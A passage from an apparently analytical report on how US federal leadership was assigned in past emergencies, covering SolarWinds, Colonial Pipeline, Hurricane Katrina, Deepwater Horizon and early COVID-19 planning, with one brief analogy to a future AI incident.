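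Neuberger's job let her convene the agencies and take disagreements to more senior officials. It did not give her legal command of the FBI or CISA, and no published account of the response describes the agencies putting their staff under her control. She was a coordinator with the President's backing, which is less than the senators' letter seemed to ask for. Congress had just created the post of National Cyber Director, but nobody held it yet. The director's duties, according to Lawfare, include preparing plans for the federal response to cyberattacks.

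The effect of the public announcement is hard to judge. It came eight weeks after the agencies announced the Cyber UCG, when CISA had already issued most of its early orders and warnings. The senators gave no example of a task that had been neglected, and GAO did not compare the response before and after the announcement.

### What the agencies learned

GAO interviewed officials from the agencies in the two groups and collected after-action reports from 12 of the 24 major federal agencies. Officials from three of the four Cyber UCG agencies said their coordination had produced good results because regular meetings gave everyone one place to share information. Three officials also credited the companies, whose information helped the government see the scale of the SolarWinds intrusion and how many organisations had patched the Exchange flaws.

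Sharing information outside the meetings was harder. An intelligence official told GAO that law enforcement, intelligence agencies and companies worked at different levels of classification, which slowed sharing. A CISA official had trouble passing on data that came from law enforcement. Both officials wanted a common channel other than email.

Missing records caused more trouble. Some agencies kept logs of network activity for only 90 or 180 days, less time than the intruders had been present, and others kept none. Eight of the 12 agencies said gaps in their logs or network coverage had prevented them from responding quickly, and five said they had needed to buy new tools or reconfigure their systems. A stronger leader might have pressed agencies to share data faster, but could not have recreated the missing logs.

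None of the lessons in GAO's report attributes a delay to the lack of an overall leader. This is evidence against the senators' complaint, but it is not conclusive, because many of the people GAO interviewed were describing their own agencies' performance.

The after-action reviews were also incomplete. PPD-41 calls for a report within 30 days, but the NSC carried out a 60-day review of the SolarWinds response and restricted who could read it. Officials told GAO that nobody would formally review the Exchange response. In May 2021, President Biden ordered DHS to set up a Cyber Safety Review Board, with SolarWinds as its first subject, but DHS had not set up the board by December.

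### The attack on Colonial Pipeline

On 7 May 2021, Colonial Pipeline found ransomware on its computers and shut down its pipeline system. The 5,500-mile network carries almost half of the East Coast's fuel. The FBI attributed the attack to DarkSide, a criminal group.

Colonial called the FBI first. Brandon Wales, CISA's acting director, told the Senate Homeland Security Committee on 11 May that the company had not contacted his agency directly and that the FBI had brought it in. PPD-41 is supposed to work this way, since it requires the first agency that learns of an incident to notify the others quickly. A company can therefore reach the right agencies without knowing how they divide the work, provided that the one it contacts passes the message on.

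At a White House briefing on 10 May, Neuberger said that Colonial had declined federal help in restoring its systems because it was satisfied with the outside firm it had hired. CISA also needed to know what had happened at Colonial so that it could warn companies with similar weaknesses, but Wales told the senators that his agency was still waiting for the technical details.

### Why the Energy Department led

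At the same briefing Elizabeth Sherwood-Randall, the President's homeland security adviser, announced that the Energy Department was "the lead agency for incident response in this case". She named CISA, the FBI, the Treasury, the Defense Department and a Transportation Department safety agency as members of the team. Nextgov's *Energy Department Leading White House Interagency Response to Pipeline Attack* (2021) reported that she had left out the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), the part of DHS that oversaw pipeline cybersecurity. DHS and the Transportation Department shared the role of sector agency for transport, which includes pipelines.

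Nextgov reported no official reason for the choice. The most likely reason is that the White House was more worried about fuel than about Colonial's computers. According to its *Fact Sheet* (2021), the White House gave its interagency group the task of keeping fuel flowing to affected communities. The Energy Department was well placed for that work. Its *Colonial Pipeline Cyber Incident* describes how the department activated its emergency organisation, analysed the effects of the shutdown and helped move supplies to places that needed them.

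TSA was also a weak candidate. GAO had found in 2019 that TSA had only six people assigned to pipeline security. Members of both parties had been trying for years to move the responsibility to the Energy Department, and Neil Chatterjee, a Republican member of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, called for the move again the day after the attack. Sherwood-Randall had been deputy secretary of energy under President Obama. Any of this could have influenced the decision, but the White House did not give any of it as a reason.

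PPD-41 has no role called "lead agency for incident response". The White House kept the FBI and CISA in the jobs the directive gives them and added the Energy Department as lead for the physical consequences. The Energy Department still needed other agencies, because getting more petrol to the Southeast by road could depend on decisions it had no power to make. For example, the Transportation Department sets limits on truck drivers' hours, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets fuel standards.

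The White House also kept overall control of the response. The Energy Department was the lead agency, but it worked under an ad hoc team of White House officials and cabinet members. According to Axios' *Inside the White House response to Colonial hack* (2021), Sherwood-Randall and Brian Deese, director of the National Economic Council, had the team in place from the Friday of the attack. Sullivan held daily calls, and the President asked for regular updates.

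### Fuel supplies and public statements

On 10 May Sherwood-Randall said there was no supply shortage and that officials were planning for one. The next day Jennifer Granholm, the Secretary of Energy, acknowledged a "supply crunch" in the Southeast and asked drivers not to hoard. She said the country had enough petrol but had to get it to the right places (Good Morning America, 2021). S&P Global's *Colonial cyberattack stirs calls for federal pipeline oversight reform* reported that some filling stations in the region were already running short, although Colonial had by then begun to return parts of the system to service.

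S&P Global attributed the local shortages to the attack and the shutdown that followed. It also reported renewed calls for mandatory regulation of pipeline operators, a criticism of security before the attack. These accounts contain no evidence that confusion over federal leadership made the shortages worse.

The lead agency shared the job of speaking for the government. Seven senior officials joined the press secretary over three days of White House briefings. Sherwood-Randall and Neuberger spoke on 10 May. Granholm, her deputy David Turk, and Alejandro Mayorkas, the Secretary of Homeland Security, spoke on 11 May, according to the White House's *Colonial Pipeline Incident* (2021). The Secretary of Transportation and the head of the EPA followed on 12 May. Each could explain a different part of the problem, and the White House's control of the briefings probably kept their accounts consistent.

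The company still made the most important decisions. Colonial announced it would restart the full system only when it believed that doing so was safe and complied with federal regulations. The FBI advises victims against paying ransoms, but Neuberger declined to answer when reporters asked whether Colonial should pay. She said companies without backups of their data were often in a difficult position.

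### What naming leads in advance had settled

| Question | SolarWinds | Colonial Pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Who investigates? | The FBI, under PPD-41 | The FBI, under PPD-41 |
| Who helps the victims? | CISA, under PPD-41 | CISA was available, but the company hired a private firm |
| Who speaks for the government? | The agencies jointly, and later Neuberger as well | White House officials and several department heads |
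| Who handles physical consequences? | The question did not arise, because the purpose was espionage | The Energy Department, which the White House chose after the attack |
| Who has the final word? | No single official over the whole response | Colonial on restarting; the White House on federal policy |

The agencies did not have to negotiate the first two answers during either emergency. The White House improvised answers to the other questions, with mixed results. It had a lead for the fuel problem within three days of the attack on Colonial, but two senior senators were still asking who led the SolarWinds response eight weeks after that response began.

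Improvising was also easier because Colonial had stopped its own pipeline before the federal government had to decide anything, and CISA could lawfully order civilian agencies to disconnect Orion. In neither case did officials have to work out who could make an unwilling company switch off a system that was still doing harm.

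## Hurricane Katrina, 2005: two federal officials in charge

When Hurricane Katrina struck the Gulf Coast on 29 August 2005, the federal government had a new plan that set out who would lead the response to a major disaster. DHS had published the National Response Plan that January, and the heads of 30 federal agencies had signed it. Federal and state officials still disagreed for weeks about who was in charge.

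More than 1,500 people died, and tens of thousands along the coast went without basic necessities for almost a week, according to the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *Hurricane Katrina* (2006). A House select committee, the White House and GAO also reviewed the federal response. They agreed that it had gone badly wrong but proposed different remedies.

### One post created by law and another by the plan

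A memo from the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure explains that the President can direct any federal agency to help after a declaration under the Stafford Act. The Act also requires the President to appoint a Federal Coordinating Officer to organise that help in the field. Before 2005 this officer led the federal response there. The National Response Plan added a Principal Federal Official, whom the Secretary of Homeland Security could choose as his personal representative.

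| | Federal Coordinating Officer | Principal Federal Official |
|---|---|---|
| Basis | The Stafford Act | The National Response Plan; no statute provided for the post |
| Chosen by | The President | The Secretary of Homeland Security |
| Area | One state | The whole disaster |
| Main task | Coordinate federal aid | Coordinate the overall federal response |
| Federal disaster money | Could commit it | Could not commit it |
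| Authority over the other official | None specified | None |

There was a reason to have both officials, because a hurricane can cross several states and each coordinating officer controls operations in only one. But the plan called the Principal Federal Official "the lead federal official" while denying that person any authority to direct the coordinating officers, who had only to "work closely with" the Principal Federal Official. *Failures in National Response Plan*, a chapter of the Senate committee's report, found that the plan gave both posts coordinating duties without clearly distinguishing them.

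The coordinating officer's power was also limited. The House select committee's report, *A Failure of Initiative* (2006), found that only this officer could commit federal funds and direct agencies under authority delegated by the President, but that the law gave the officer no command over other agencies. This probably means that a coordinating officer could assign another agency a paid task but could not take charge of its operations, least of all the Defense Department's.

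DHS had some warning that people would confuse the two posts. In April 2005 it ran an exercise called TOPOFF 3, which simulated a plague outbreak in New Jersey and a chemical attack in Connecticut. It was the only large exercise of the plan before Katrina. The department's inspector general later found that participants had been unsure what each official was supposed to do. According to the Senate committee, DHS appears to have done little about the problem before the hurricane season.

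### From landfall to a merged post

The main decisions about leadership came in this order:

- On Saturday 27 August President Bush declared an emergency in parts of Louisiana. Under the plan, this automatically made Katrina an Incident of National Significance, the plan's category for events that need a coordinated federal response.
- On Monday 29 August Katrina made landfall, and the levees protecting New Orleans failed.
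- On Tuesday 30 August Michael Chertoff, the Secretary of Homeland Security, declared Katrina an Incident of National Significance and appointed Michael Brown, the director of FEMA, as Principal Federal Official.
- In the second week of September Chertoff replaced Brown with Vice Admiral Thad Allen of the Coast Guard.
- In late September the government also made Allen the Federal Coordinating Officer for Louisiana, Mississippi and Alabama.

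Chertoff's declaration on 30 August had no legal effect, because the President's emergency declaration three days earlier had already placed Katrina in the same category. Chertoff told Congress that he knew this and had only wanted to document his decisions before a cabinet meeting. But Robert Stephan, who had led the writing of the plan, told the Senate committee that his staff had drafted a memo about Brown's appointment and someone in the secretary's office had added the declaration. He said the office did not seem to notice the error until he pointed it out.

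Even the congressional investigators disagreed about how the plan worked. The House committee criticised Chertoff for failing to designate an Incident of National Significance by Saturday, while the Senate committee concluded that Katrina had become one that day without any action by him. If the Senate committee was right, Chertoff's more serious delay was in choosing a Principal Federal Official, a decision the plan did leave to him.

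Brown's appointment also broke the plan's rules. A Principal Federal Official was supposed to give up all other duties and, except in extenuating circumstances, complete a training programme first. Brown had not taken the training and continued to run FEMA. Michael Jackson, the deputy secretary, argued that the two jobs were compatible because the FEMA director's normal work was managing disasters. The Senate committee disagreed because a FEMA director must also run an agency and watch for the next disaster, and Hurricane Rita threatened the Gulf Coast within weeks.

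Officials described the job as more powerful than it was. EHS Today reported at the time that Brown would lead the deployment and coordination of "all federal response resources and forces" in the region. Chertoff later told the House committee that Brown had been his "battlefield commander". But Brown said he had tried to let the coordinating officers carry on as usual and bring policy questions to him.

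Chertoff had more power than Brown throughout. Knight Ridder reporters who reviewed federal documents found that he could have ordered agencies into action before the storm without a state's request (Sun Journal, 2005). Brown had only limited authority to do so until his appointment about 36 hours after landfall. The plan therefore provided a senior official who could act early, but the House committee found that Chertoff had used his main powers "late, ineffectively, or not at all".

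### Allen's separate command

Chertoff said in the statement announcing the change that Brown would return to running FEMA nationally (reproduced in Government Technology, *FEMA Director Mike Brown Relieved from Katrina*). Allen, the Coast Guard's third-ranking official, had been leading rescue and relief work in New Orleans (NPR, 2005).

The conflict between the two posts then became sharper. William Lokey, the coordinating officer for Louisiana, and his deputy Scott Wells told House investigators that Brown had stayed within the role of a Principal Federal Official. In their view, Allen exceeded it by setting up a separate command in New Orleans and directing operations himself. Jeff Smith, a senior Louisiana emergency official, complained of "literally three separate Federal commands", according to the House report's chapter on command and control in *A Failure of Initiative*:

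- Lokey's office, which worked with the state in Baton Rouge;
- the Principal Federal Official's staff, who dealt directly with the governor and the mayor of New Orleans;
- the military's Joint Task Force Katrina, under General Russel Honoré, who took requests from local officials without going through Lokey.

Lokey admitted that he was "not in charge of all the federal operations in the field", but he praised Honoré for getting things moving when normal procedures had broken down.

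DHS eventually recognised that Allen lacked the legal authority to commit federal funds or assign work to agencies. It then made him the coordinating officer for all three states, which solved that problem and ended the rivalry between the posts. This change came almost two weeks after his initial appointment according to the House committee, and about three weeks after it according to the Senate committee. Stephan said that the people who wrote the plan had never contemplated one person holding both posts.

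The merger caused a new problem in Mississippi, where William Carwile had been the coordinating officer and had worked closely with the state. Carwile argued that a coordinating officer should be based in one state and work with its officials every day, and he said that Allen had paid no attention to Mississippi until then. The House committee, which described Carwile as one of FEMA's most respected coordinating officers, said that confusion over the posts prompted him to resign.

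Allen took over well after the worst delays. Evacuations from the Superdome, the convention center and a crowded highway interchange in New Orleans were complete by Saturday 3 September, so his rivalry with the coordinating officers cannot explain why people at those sites had to wait. Other leadership failures may explain it, including Chertoff's late decisions and the military's separate chain of command.

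### Delays that investigators tied to unclear command

The evacuation of the Superdome, the stadium where thousands of people had taken shelter, is the clearest example. On Tuesday night Phil Parr, a FEMA official in New Orleans, worked with the Louisiana National Guard on a plan to fly people out by helicopter. They expected to begin on Wednesday morning and finish in about 30 hours. Governor Kathleen Blanco had told the head of the state's National Guard to ask Honoré for active-duty troops, and nobody informed FEMA. Early on Wednesday the head of the Guard ordered his officers at the stadium to stop planning because Honoré would take charge. Parr told the Senate committee that this delayed the evacuation by 24 hours. His estimate assumes the plan would have worked, but the duplicated planning is well documented.

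Search and rescue teams saved many lives but did not agree on where to take the people they rescued. Some survivors spent days in shelters or on high ground without food or water, and House investigators blamed the lack of coordination among local, state and federal teams. Wells said senior Coast Guard officers refused to plan joint operations with FEMA and the state. Captain Bruce Jones, who ran the Coast Guard's air operations, thought two separate air commands had divided the work effectively. Both may be right, since separate commands can work well for helicopter crews and still leave nobody responsible for survivors once they reach dry land.

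Some officials diverted trucks of supplies without telling others, which caused confusion over deliveries. Local and state officials also asked several federal offices for the same things. Lokey told Senate investigators that this led to duplicated requests and gaps.

Hospitals faced a similar problem. Some told House investigators that Army and FEMA officials had inspected their buildings and promised to return, but never did. The House committee found that confusion about who was supposed to evacuate patients caused delays, "with sometimes fatal consequences". This is the committee's most direct link between unclear command and deaths, although its chapter on command doesn't give the number of deaths.

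According to *Failures in National Response Plan*, federal police arrived late partly because of confusion over how two departments should share the lead. The plan made DHS and the Justice Department jointly responsible for public safety and security but did not explain how they should divide the work. The departments had not settled the question before the storm, although the plan had allowed 60 days for such preparations.

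FEMA could not command the Defense Department either. On Thursday 1 September, it first approached the Pentagon about taking over the supply of food, water and other goods. A defence official replied that the request had to go to Donald Rumsfeld, the Secretary of Defense. The department approved the orders on Saturday, and settling seven further assignments took several more days. The House committee concluded that only the President could bring in active-duty forces quickly.

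The late buses are harder to blame on unclear command. They resulted mainly from Chertoff's failure to use his authority in time and from poor handling of information. On Monday evening Marty Bahamonde, a FEMA official, flew over New Orleans and saw that a levee had broken and that most of the city was under water, but the DHS operations center did not treat the breach as confirmed that night. Parr made the first federal decision to obtain buses on Tuesday, after he saw water approaching the Superdome, and they did not arrive in large numbers until Thursday. The House committee thought the government might have had buses and boats ready if Chertoff had convened his senior interagency group before landfall.

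### Harm that had other causes

Clearer federal leadership could not have prevented much of the damage. The levees could withstand roughly a Category 3 hurricane, and their failure flooded the city. The evacuation was also late. On Sunday morning, a day before landfall, President Bush was still urging Blanco by phone to order people out of New Orleans.

The storm also destroyed many of the places from which local officials had expected to run the response. New Orleans abandoned its emergency center when City Hall flooded, and several Mississippi counties lost theirs. For 11 days, Louisiana's emergency center could not hold a conference call with the parishes. FEMA had a command vehicle with about 30 workstations, but it was too big to enter the flooded city.

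Local command was confused too. At the Superdome, National Guard officers thought the New Orleans police were in charge, while the senior police officer thought the Guard was. Even a single federal leader would have had to settle this with the state and the city.

House investigators concluded that failures at every level of government had cost lives, according to WUTC's *White House Report* (2006). None of these accounts separates deaths caused by confused leadership from deaths caused by flooding, late evacuation, lost communications or slow decisions. Estimating the deaths from confused leadership would require knowing when help would have arrived under a clearer chain of command, and the Superdome is one of the few places where anyone could answer that even roughly.

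### Why Mississippi organised itself sooner

Mississippi had the same federal plan and the same two posts, but its officials organised themselves much faster. After two or three days of what they called chaos, Carwile and Robert Latham, the state's emergency director, had a working unified command. In Louisiana, the federal and state coordinating officers did not set joint priorities until 11 September or produce a joint action plan until 14 September.

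Carwile and Latham gave much of the credit to training. State and local responders in Mississippi had practised the standard system for organising an emergency response, and one member of Carwile's team had written a handbook on it. Louisiana had to bring in consultants to teach the basics two days after landfall. Carwile and Latham had also been working side by side since the Saturday before the storm. Latham said they were "joined at the hip" and that neither made a decision without the other's knowledge.

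The comparison isn't entirely fair to Louisiana, which had a flooded major city, continuing danger after the storm and an emergency office with fewer than 50 people. Still, Mississippi's experience suggests that officials can work around an ambiguous plan if they have trained for it and already trust one another.

### What investigators wanted and what Congress changed

GAO thought the main weakness was in leadership. It found that failing to name a single official to lead the whole federal response had made matters worse, according to WUNC's *Fragmented Government Slowed Katrina Response* (2006). PBS NewsHour's *Report Finds Federal Leadership Lacking in Wake of Katrina* (2006) reported that GAO wanted one person "directly responsible to the president" to lead and coordinate the federal work in a catastrophe.

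Frances Townsend, the President's homeland security adviser, led the review behind the White House's *The Federal Response to Hurricane Katrina* (2006). The report made more than 100 recommendations and called for a stronger federal role in the largest disasters, including greater use of the military. It also warned against simply handing such disasters to the Defense Department, according to the Los Angeles Times' *White House Reports Lessons From Katrina*. The Senate committee went furthest, calling on Congress to dissolve FEMA, as American City & County's *Senate Homeland Security Committee* reported.

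Congress kept FEMA and strengthened its position within DHS. The Post-Katrina Emergency Management Reform Act, which President Bush signed in October 2006, made several changes to who leads:

- It made the head of FEMA the principal adviser on emergency management to the President and the Secretary of Homeland Security, and required that person to have emergency management experience.
- It required the national plan to set out a clear chain of command, with roles for the head of FEMA and the Federal Coordinating Officer.
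- It barred the Principal Federal Official from directing the coordinating officer or replacing the command structure at the scene.
- It let the federal government send urgent help after a disaster declaration without waiting for a specific request from a state.

The limit on the Principal Federal Official was already in the 2005 plan, but now it had the force of law. According to Lokey and Wells, Allen had exceeded it. Later spending laws also barred DHS from paying for a Principal Federal Official in disasters declared under the Stafford Act. DHS replaced the plan with the National Response Framework in 2008. Allen coordinated the federal response to the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010.

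GAO had wanted a single leader who reported to the President, but the act did not create one. The head of FEMA still answers to the Secretary of Homeland Security, who remains the principal federal official for domestic incidents under the 2003 directive HSPD-5. The coordinating officer's authority still depends on a Stafford Act declaration, so an emergency that does not qualify has no such officer.

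## Deepwater Horizon, 2010: a lead fixed by law and a company that held the equipment

The Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico on 20 April 2010, killing 11 men. Nearly 5 million barrels of oil escaped from the well beneath it, according to GPO's *Deep Water* (2011), the report of the national commission that investigated the spill. Officials had argued for weeks after Katrina about who was in charge, but this time a law passed twenty years earlier had put the Coast Guard in charge of the response at sea. The law also required BP, which held the lease, to pay for the cleanup and carry out much of it.

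### The Oil Pollution Act and the National Contingency Plan

Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act of 1990 after the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled its oil in Alaska. The act directed the President to expand the National Contingency Plan, a set of federal regulations on oil and chemical spills that dates from 1968. The National Oil Spill Commission's *Decision-Making Within the Unified Command*, a draft paper by the commission's staff, describes who does what under the plan:

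- The Federal On-Scene Coordinator directs the response and has the final word when others disagree. The Coast Guard provides this officer for coastal waters and the EPA for spills on land.
- The "responsible party", in this case BP, normally does the cleanup under the coordinator's supervision and bears the cost. If a spill substantially threatens public health or welfare, the coordinator must direct all of the work.
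- The affected state sends its own coordinator to a unified command with the federal coordinator and the company.
- For a "Spill of National Significance", the head of the Coast Guard can name a National Incident Commander, who speaks to the public and coordinates resources nationally. The on-scene coordinator still runs operations.

The plan relies on the company because the company knows its own facility best, and because the government would otherwise have to recover its costs in court. The government and the company both want the leak stopped quickly. They have less reason to agree on its size, since the Clean Water Act set a civil penalty of up to $1,000 for each barrel spilled, or $3,000 in cases of gross negligence.

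The federal lead on an oil spill has much more legal power than a lead agency under PPD-41. The Clean Water Act lets the President direct federal, state and private efforts to remove oil, and presidents have delegated this power to Coast Guard officers in the field. An officer could therefore give BP a binding order.

Even so, authority at the top was less settled. Admiral Thad Allen, who had taken over the Katrina response in 2005, was head of the Coast Guard when he became National Incident Commander. In the U.S. Coast Guard's *National Incident Commander's Report* (2010), he wrote that he lost the power to direct BP when he gave up his Coast Guard post on 25 May, and that Janet Napolitano, the Secretary of Homeland Security, had to delegate it to him again. He also complained that his role was nearly identical to the one HSPD-5 gives the secretary, and that nobody had reconciled the two.

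Cabinet officials took over some decisions that the plan assigns to others. Agency heads replaced the usual members on the first conference call of the National Response Team, the plan's committee of federal agencies, and Napolitano chaired the call. Lisa Jackson, the head of the EPA, later took charge of deciding whether to use chemical dispersants, which the plan leaves to a regional team. The National Oil Spill Commission's staff found that responders and the public could no longer tell who had authority over such decisions.

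### From the explosion to the cap

It took 87 days to stop the oil:

- On 20 April the well blew out and the rig caught fire. The rig sank two days later.
- From 21 April to 5 May BP and Transocean, the rig's owner, used remotely operated vehicles to try to close the blowout preventer, a 53-foot stack of valves on top of the well.
- On 29 April the Coast Guard declared the first Spill of National Significance. Allen became National Incident Commander the next day.
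- On 7 May BP tried to place a 98-ton dome over the main leak, but icy slush formed from gas and seawater and clogged it.
- From 26 to 28 May BP pumped heavy drilling mud into the well to force the oil back down. This "top kill" failed.
- On 3 June BP fitted a loose cap that piped some of the oil to a ship.
- On 12 July BP finished installing a tight cap, called a capping stack, and on 15 July closed it.

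BP later sealed the well with cement, and Allen declared it dead on 19 September.

### Supervising BP with BP's own equipment

The wellhead was 5,000 feet underwater. BP operated the vehicles that could reach it and controlled the ships above, so even government scientists needed the company's help to take a picture or a sample. The Coast Guard's experience was mostly in removing oil from the surface.

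The government's experts on deep wells worked at the Minerals Management Service (MMS), the Interior Department agency that regulated offshore drilling. According to the National Oil Spill Commission's *Stopping the Spill*, another draft by the commission's staff, the MMS had at most five employees supervising BP's work in Houston. One of them worked more than 80 hours a week and still missed over half the BP engineering meetings he was supposed to attend. When senior Interior officials asked what the MMS would do if the government took over the well, two employees each said it would hire a major oil company.

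BP needed approval from the MMS and the Coast Guard for its procedures at the wellhead. In the first weeks, officials at both agencies mainly checked that a procedure was safe and followed the rules, and did not judge whether it was likely to work.

On 10 May President Obama told Steven Chu, the Secretary of Energy and a Nobel Prize-winning physicist, to assemble a team of scientists. The National Contingency Plan gave Chu's department no role, and most of the team had to learn about deepwater wells as they went. BP answered their questions but did not volunteer information, so they had to know what to ask for. Coordination within the government was also poor. The scientists from the national laboratories worked on the eighteenth floor of BP's headquarters and the MMS worked on the third, and one MMS employee who spent more than two months there never dealt with the scientists.

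The government took more control after the top kill failed. While BP's engineers were discussing the failure in private, an MMS regional director and a Coast Guard admiral walked in and insisted on their right to be there. In June the Coast Guard ordered BP to submit its containment plans for review before acting on them, and in July Allen began authorising the major steps himself. Paul Tooms, BP's vice president of engineering, thought the scientists slowed the work down. The government believed that a company whose well had just blown out needed others to question how it judged risk.

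An AI developer could be in BP's position if only its staff could stop a harmful model running on its systems. But no statute like the Oil Pollution Act lets a federal agency direct the developer's response and requires the developer to pay for it.

### What the flow estimates cost

The government's figure for the leak was far too low for the first five weeks.

| When | Estimated flow, barrels a day | Who produced it |
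|---|---|---|
| Until 28 April | 1,000 | BP |
| 28 April to 27 May | 5,000 | Scientists at the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration |
| Late May | At least 12,000 to 25,000 | A government team of flow specialists |
| August, looking back at early May | About 60,000 | Government scientists |

The official figure in early May was therefore about one-twelfth of the later estimate. According to Grist (2010), the commission's staff traced an early estimate to a rough guess by one government scientist who was not an expert on flow rates. BP argued that the government's final total of 4.9 million barrels was 20 to 50 percent too high, but even half that total would have been many times the original estimate. BP also had a financial reason not to help outsiders measure the flow. At a possible penalty of $1,000 a barrel, the difference between 5,000 and 60,000 barrels a day was $55 million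 a day.

Coast Guard officers said the low figures made no difference to the cleanup, because they always planned for the worst case. The effect on work at the wellhead is clearer. BP had predicted that the dome would remove about 85 percent of the escaping oil, but the ship waiting to receive it could process only 15,000 barrels a day. Government officials told the commission's staff that the heavy flow was also partly why the dome clogged so quickly.

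The low official estimate of the flow affected the top kill more. Tooms said the procedure was unlikely to work if the well was releasing more than 15,000 barrels a day. Engineers from the national laboratories had modelled it using the official figure of 5,000. On the day the top kill began, a BP engineer told a senior official that the limit was about 13,000 barrels a day. The official replied that the government was about to publish a higher estimate, and BP went ahead anyway.

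BP probably misdiagnosed the failure. It told the government that safety disks in the well's casing had most likely given way, letting the mud escape into the surrounding rock. If so, sealing the well could drive oil out through the rock and up from the seabed, where it would be nearly impossible to contain. BP and the government therefore put aside the idea of capping the well and concentrated on collecting the oil. Several government scientists later told the National Oil Spill Commission's staff that the well had more likely been flowing too fast for the mud to hold it back.

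BP did not start serious planning for the capping stack until mid-June. It is uncertain how much sooner it could have closed the well with a better estimate of the flow, because officials also worried that the damaged blowout preventer might not bear the weight of a second one. Each extra week put roughly 200,000 barrels into the Gulf, since about 55,000 barrels a day were coming out and BP's ships could handle only about 25,000.

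On the night of 15 July, the government had better information, from accurate gauges it had pressed BP to install. Pressure in the newly closed cap was just over 6,600 pounds per square inch, between the 6,000 that would have suggested serious damage and the 7,500 that would have been reassuring. Chu's advisers concluded that oil was leaking into the rock and that BP should reopen the well. Kevin Cook, the Coast Guard admiral who had walked in on BP's meeting, reminded them of an agreement made before the test to wait 24 hours if the pressure fell in that range. Overnight Paul Hsieh, a scientist at the U.S. Geological Survey, used a mobile phone photo of the readings to build a model of the oil reservoir. It explained the low pressure without a significant leak, and the cap stayed shut.

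The early underestimates also damaged trust. Legal Planet's *BP Deep Water Horizon Oil Commission Takes on All Sides* (2010) quotes the commission's staff, who wrote that the underestimates made the government look "either not fully competent" or "not fully candid".

### Why governors and parishes resisted

Gulf Coast officials knew how to respond to hurricanes, when the state leads and the federal government supports it under the Stafford Act. The National Contingency Plan reverses those roles. According to the National Oil Spill Commission's staff, advisers to Louisiana's governor, Bobby Jindal, reportedly spent days working out which system applied. After about eleven days, Jindal replaced the state's designated coordinator in the unified command with himself. The other four Gulf governors also made themselves state coordinators at some point. In Louisiana, every decision then had to go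 through the governor's office, which slowed the work.

State officials had signed the local spill plans, but senior politicians had taken little part in writing them. When shown a plan, one state official reportedly said "I didn't sign that", although his signature was on it. A Coast Guard officer took him to mean that nobody had explained what he was signing. The regional plan did not mention local officials. The Coast Guard had practised for a major spill as recently as March 2010, but no cabinet-level officials took part.

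BP's money let states and parishes, Louisiana's equivalent of counties, bypass the federal command. On 5 May the company gave Louisiana, Mississippi, Alabama and Florida $25 million each. Some of the money bought boom, the floating barrier that holds back oil, and this left the Coast Guard with less boom to put where it was most needed. Local leaders wanted boom along the whole shore, and the Coast Guard laid it even in channels where strong currents made it useless. When a storm approached in July, several parish presidents ordered that no equipment leave their parishes, and Coast Guard crews were threatened with arrest if they moved it.

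### Louisiana's sand berms

On 8 May Jindal and Billy Nungesser, the president of Plaquemines Parish, proposed dredging sand to build long barriers, or berms, off the Louisiana coast. They argued oil would be easier to clean off sand than out of marshes, and they wanted BP to pay. The Army Corps of Engineers did not immediately approve the application because it feared the berms would disrupt the tides. Government scientists also doubted the berms would work, according to IADC's *Sand Berms*, an archived page from the commission's website.

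The Corps issued an emergency permit on 27 May, after Nungesser's complaints made national news. The commission's staff later found that officials had approved the project largely because of pressure from Louisiana politicians and President Obama, according to SEJ, a society of environmental journalists. Allen looked for a compromise, asking in an email quoted in Newser's *$220M Sand Berms Captured .02% of Gulf Oil* whether the government could choose a few easy projects, "call them prototypes" and offer them to Jindal.

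Louisiana officials claimed in May that they could already have built 10 miles of berms with a faster permit. Contractors had finished about 6 percent of the project when BP closed the well, and 10 miles took five months and cost about $220 million, according to JLC's *Louisiana Oil-Spill Berms Under Study*. Even by generous estimates, the berms caught only around 1,000 barrels of oil, at a cost of at least $220,000 per barrel. Burning, skimming and dispersants dealt with between 890,000 and 1.85 million barrels. The commission acknowledged that the berms might help restore the coast, but its final report called them the "least effective response technology".

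### What the commission and Allen wanted to change

The commission's final report found that neither the industry nor the government had been ready to contain a deepwater blowout, according to a summary by ARCUS. Being in charge by law had not given the Coast Guard engineers who understood the well, its own measurement of the leak, or the governors' cooperation. The commission's staff suggested that the government employ more petroleum engineers, prioritize accurate flow estimates early in a spill, and involve state politicians in planning before one happens. They also raised the possibility of stronger federal direction in the largest spills.

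Allen thought the basic system was sound and blamed its "political and social nullification" on people who did not understand or accept it. In the U.S. Coast Guard report, he asked that the President appoint future National Incident Commanders and that the post carry its own power to direct the company. He had also suggested putting an independent person in charge of BP's spending on the response, so the public would not suspect the company of cutting corners to protect its shareholders. He dropped the idea because he thought people were mistaking their distrust of BP for a flaw in the law.

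## COVID-19, 2020: a lead that changed during the emergency

The lead federal agency changed during the COVID-19 pandemic, which had killed more than 370,000 Americans by January 2021. Federal plans had given the lead to the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS). On 18 March 2020, with cases rising across the country, the White House moved it to FEMA, which had never led the response to a national pandemic. In the Gulf oil spill ten years earlier, the Coast Guard had kept the lead throughout.

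### The plans in force before 2020

The Biological Incident Annex of January 2017 and the Pandemic Crisis Action Plan, revised in January 2018, made HHS the lead federal agency for a nationwide influenza pandemic. FEMA was to coordinate support for the wider response, because a severe pandemic would also disrupt transport, power and other services. Both plans followed PPD-44, the 2016 directive that allows a department other than DHS to lead when a threat is unusual.

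The law only partly supported HHS's role as lead. The Public Health Service Act puts the health secretary in charge of the federal public health and medical response, but gives HHS few means of directing other departments. Neither plan explained how the government would organise itself with HHS in charge. HSPD-5 also remained in force, and it points to the Secretary of Homeland Security as lead instead.

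### Crimson Contagion

In 2019 HHS tested these arrangements in a series of exercises called Crimson Contagion. The series began in January with a discussion inside HHS, continued with a Chicago exercise and a seminar for federal agencies, and ended with a four-day simulation from 13 to 16 August. HHS's *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* (2020) lists the participants in the simulation:

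- 19 federal departments and agencies, and the NSC;
- 12 states and 15 tribal nations and pueblos;
- 74 local health departments and regional coalitions;
- 87 hospitals and more than 100 private health organisations.

In the scenario, tourists caught a new strain of H7N9 influenza in China and flew home with it. The first American case appeared in Chicago, and the simulation started 47 days later, after HHS had declared a public health emergency. The players received forecasts of 110 million illnesses, 7.7 million hospital admissions and 586,000 deaths in the United States. The vaccines in the federal stockpile did not match the virus.

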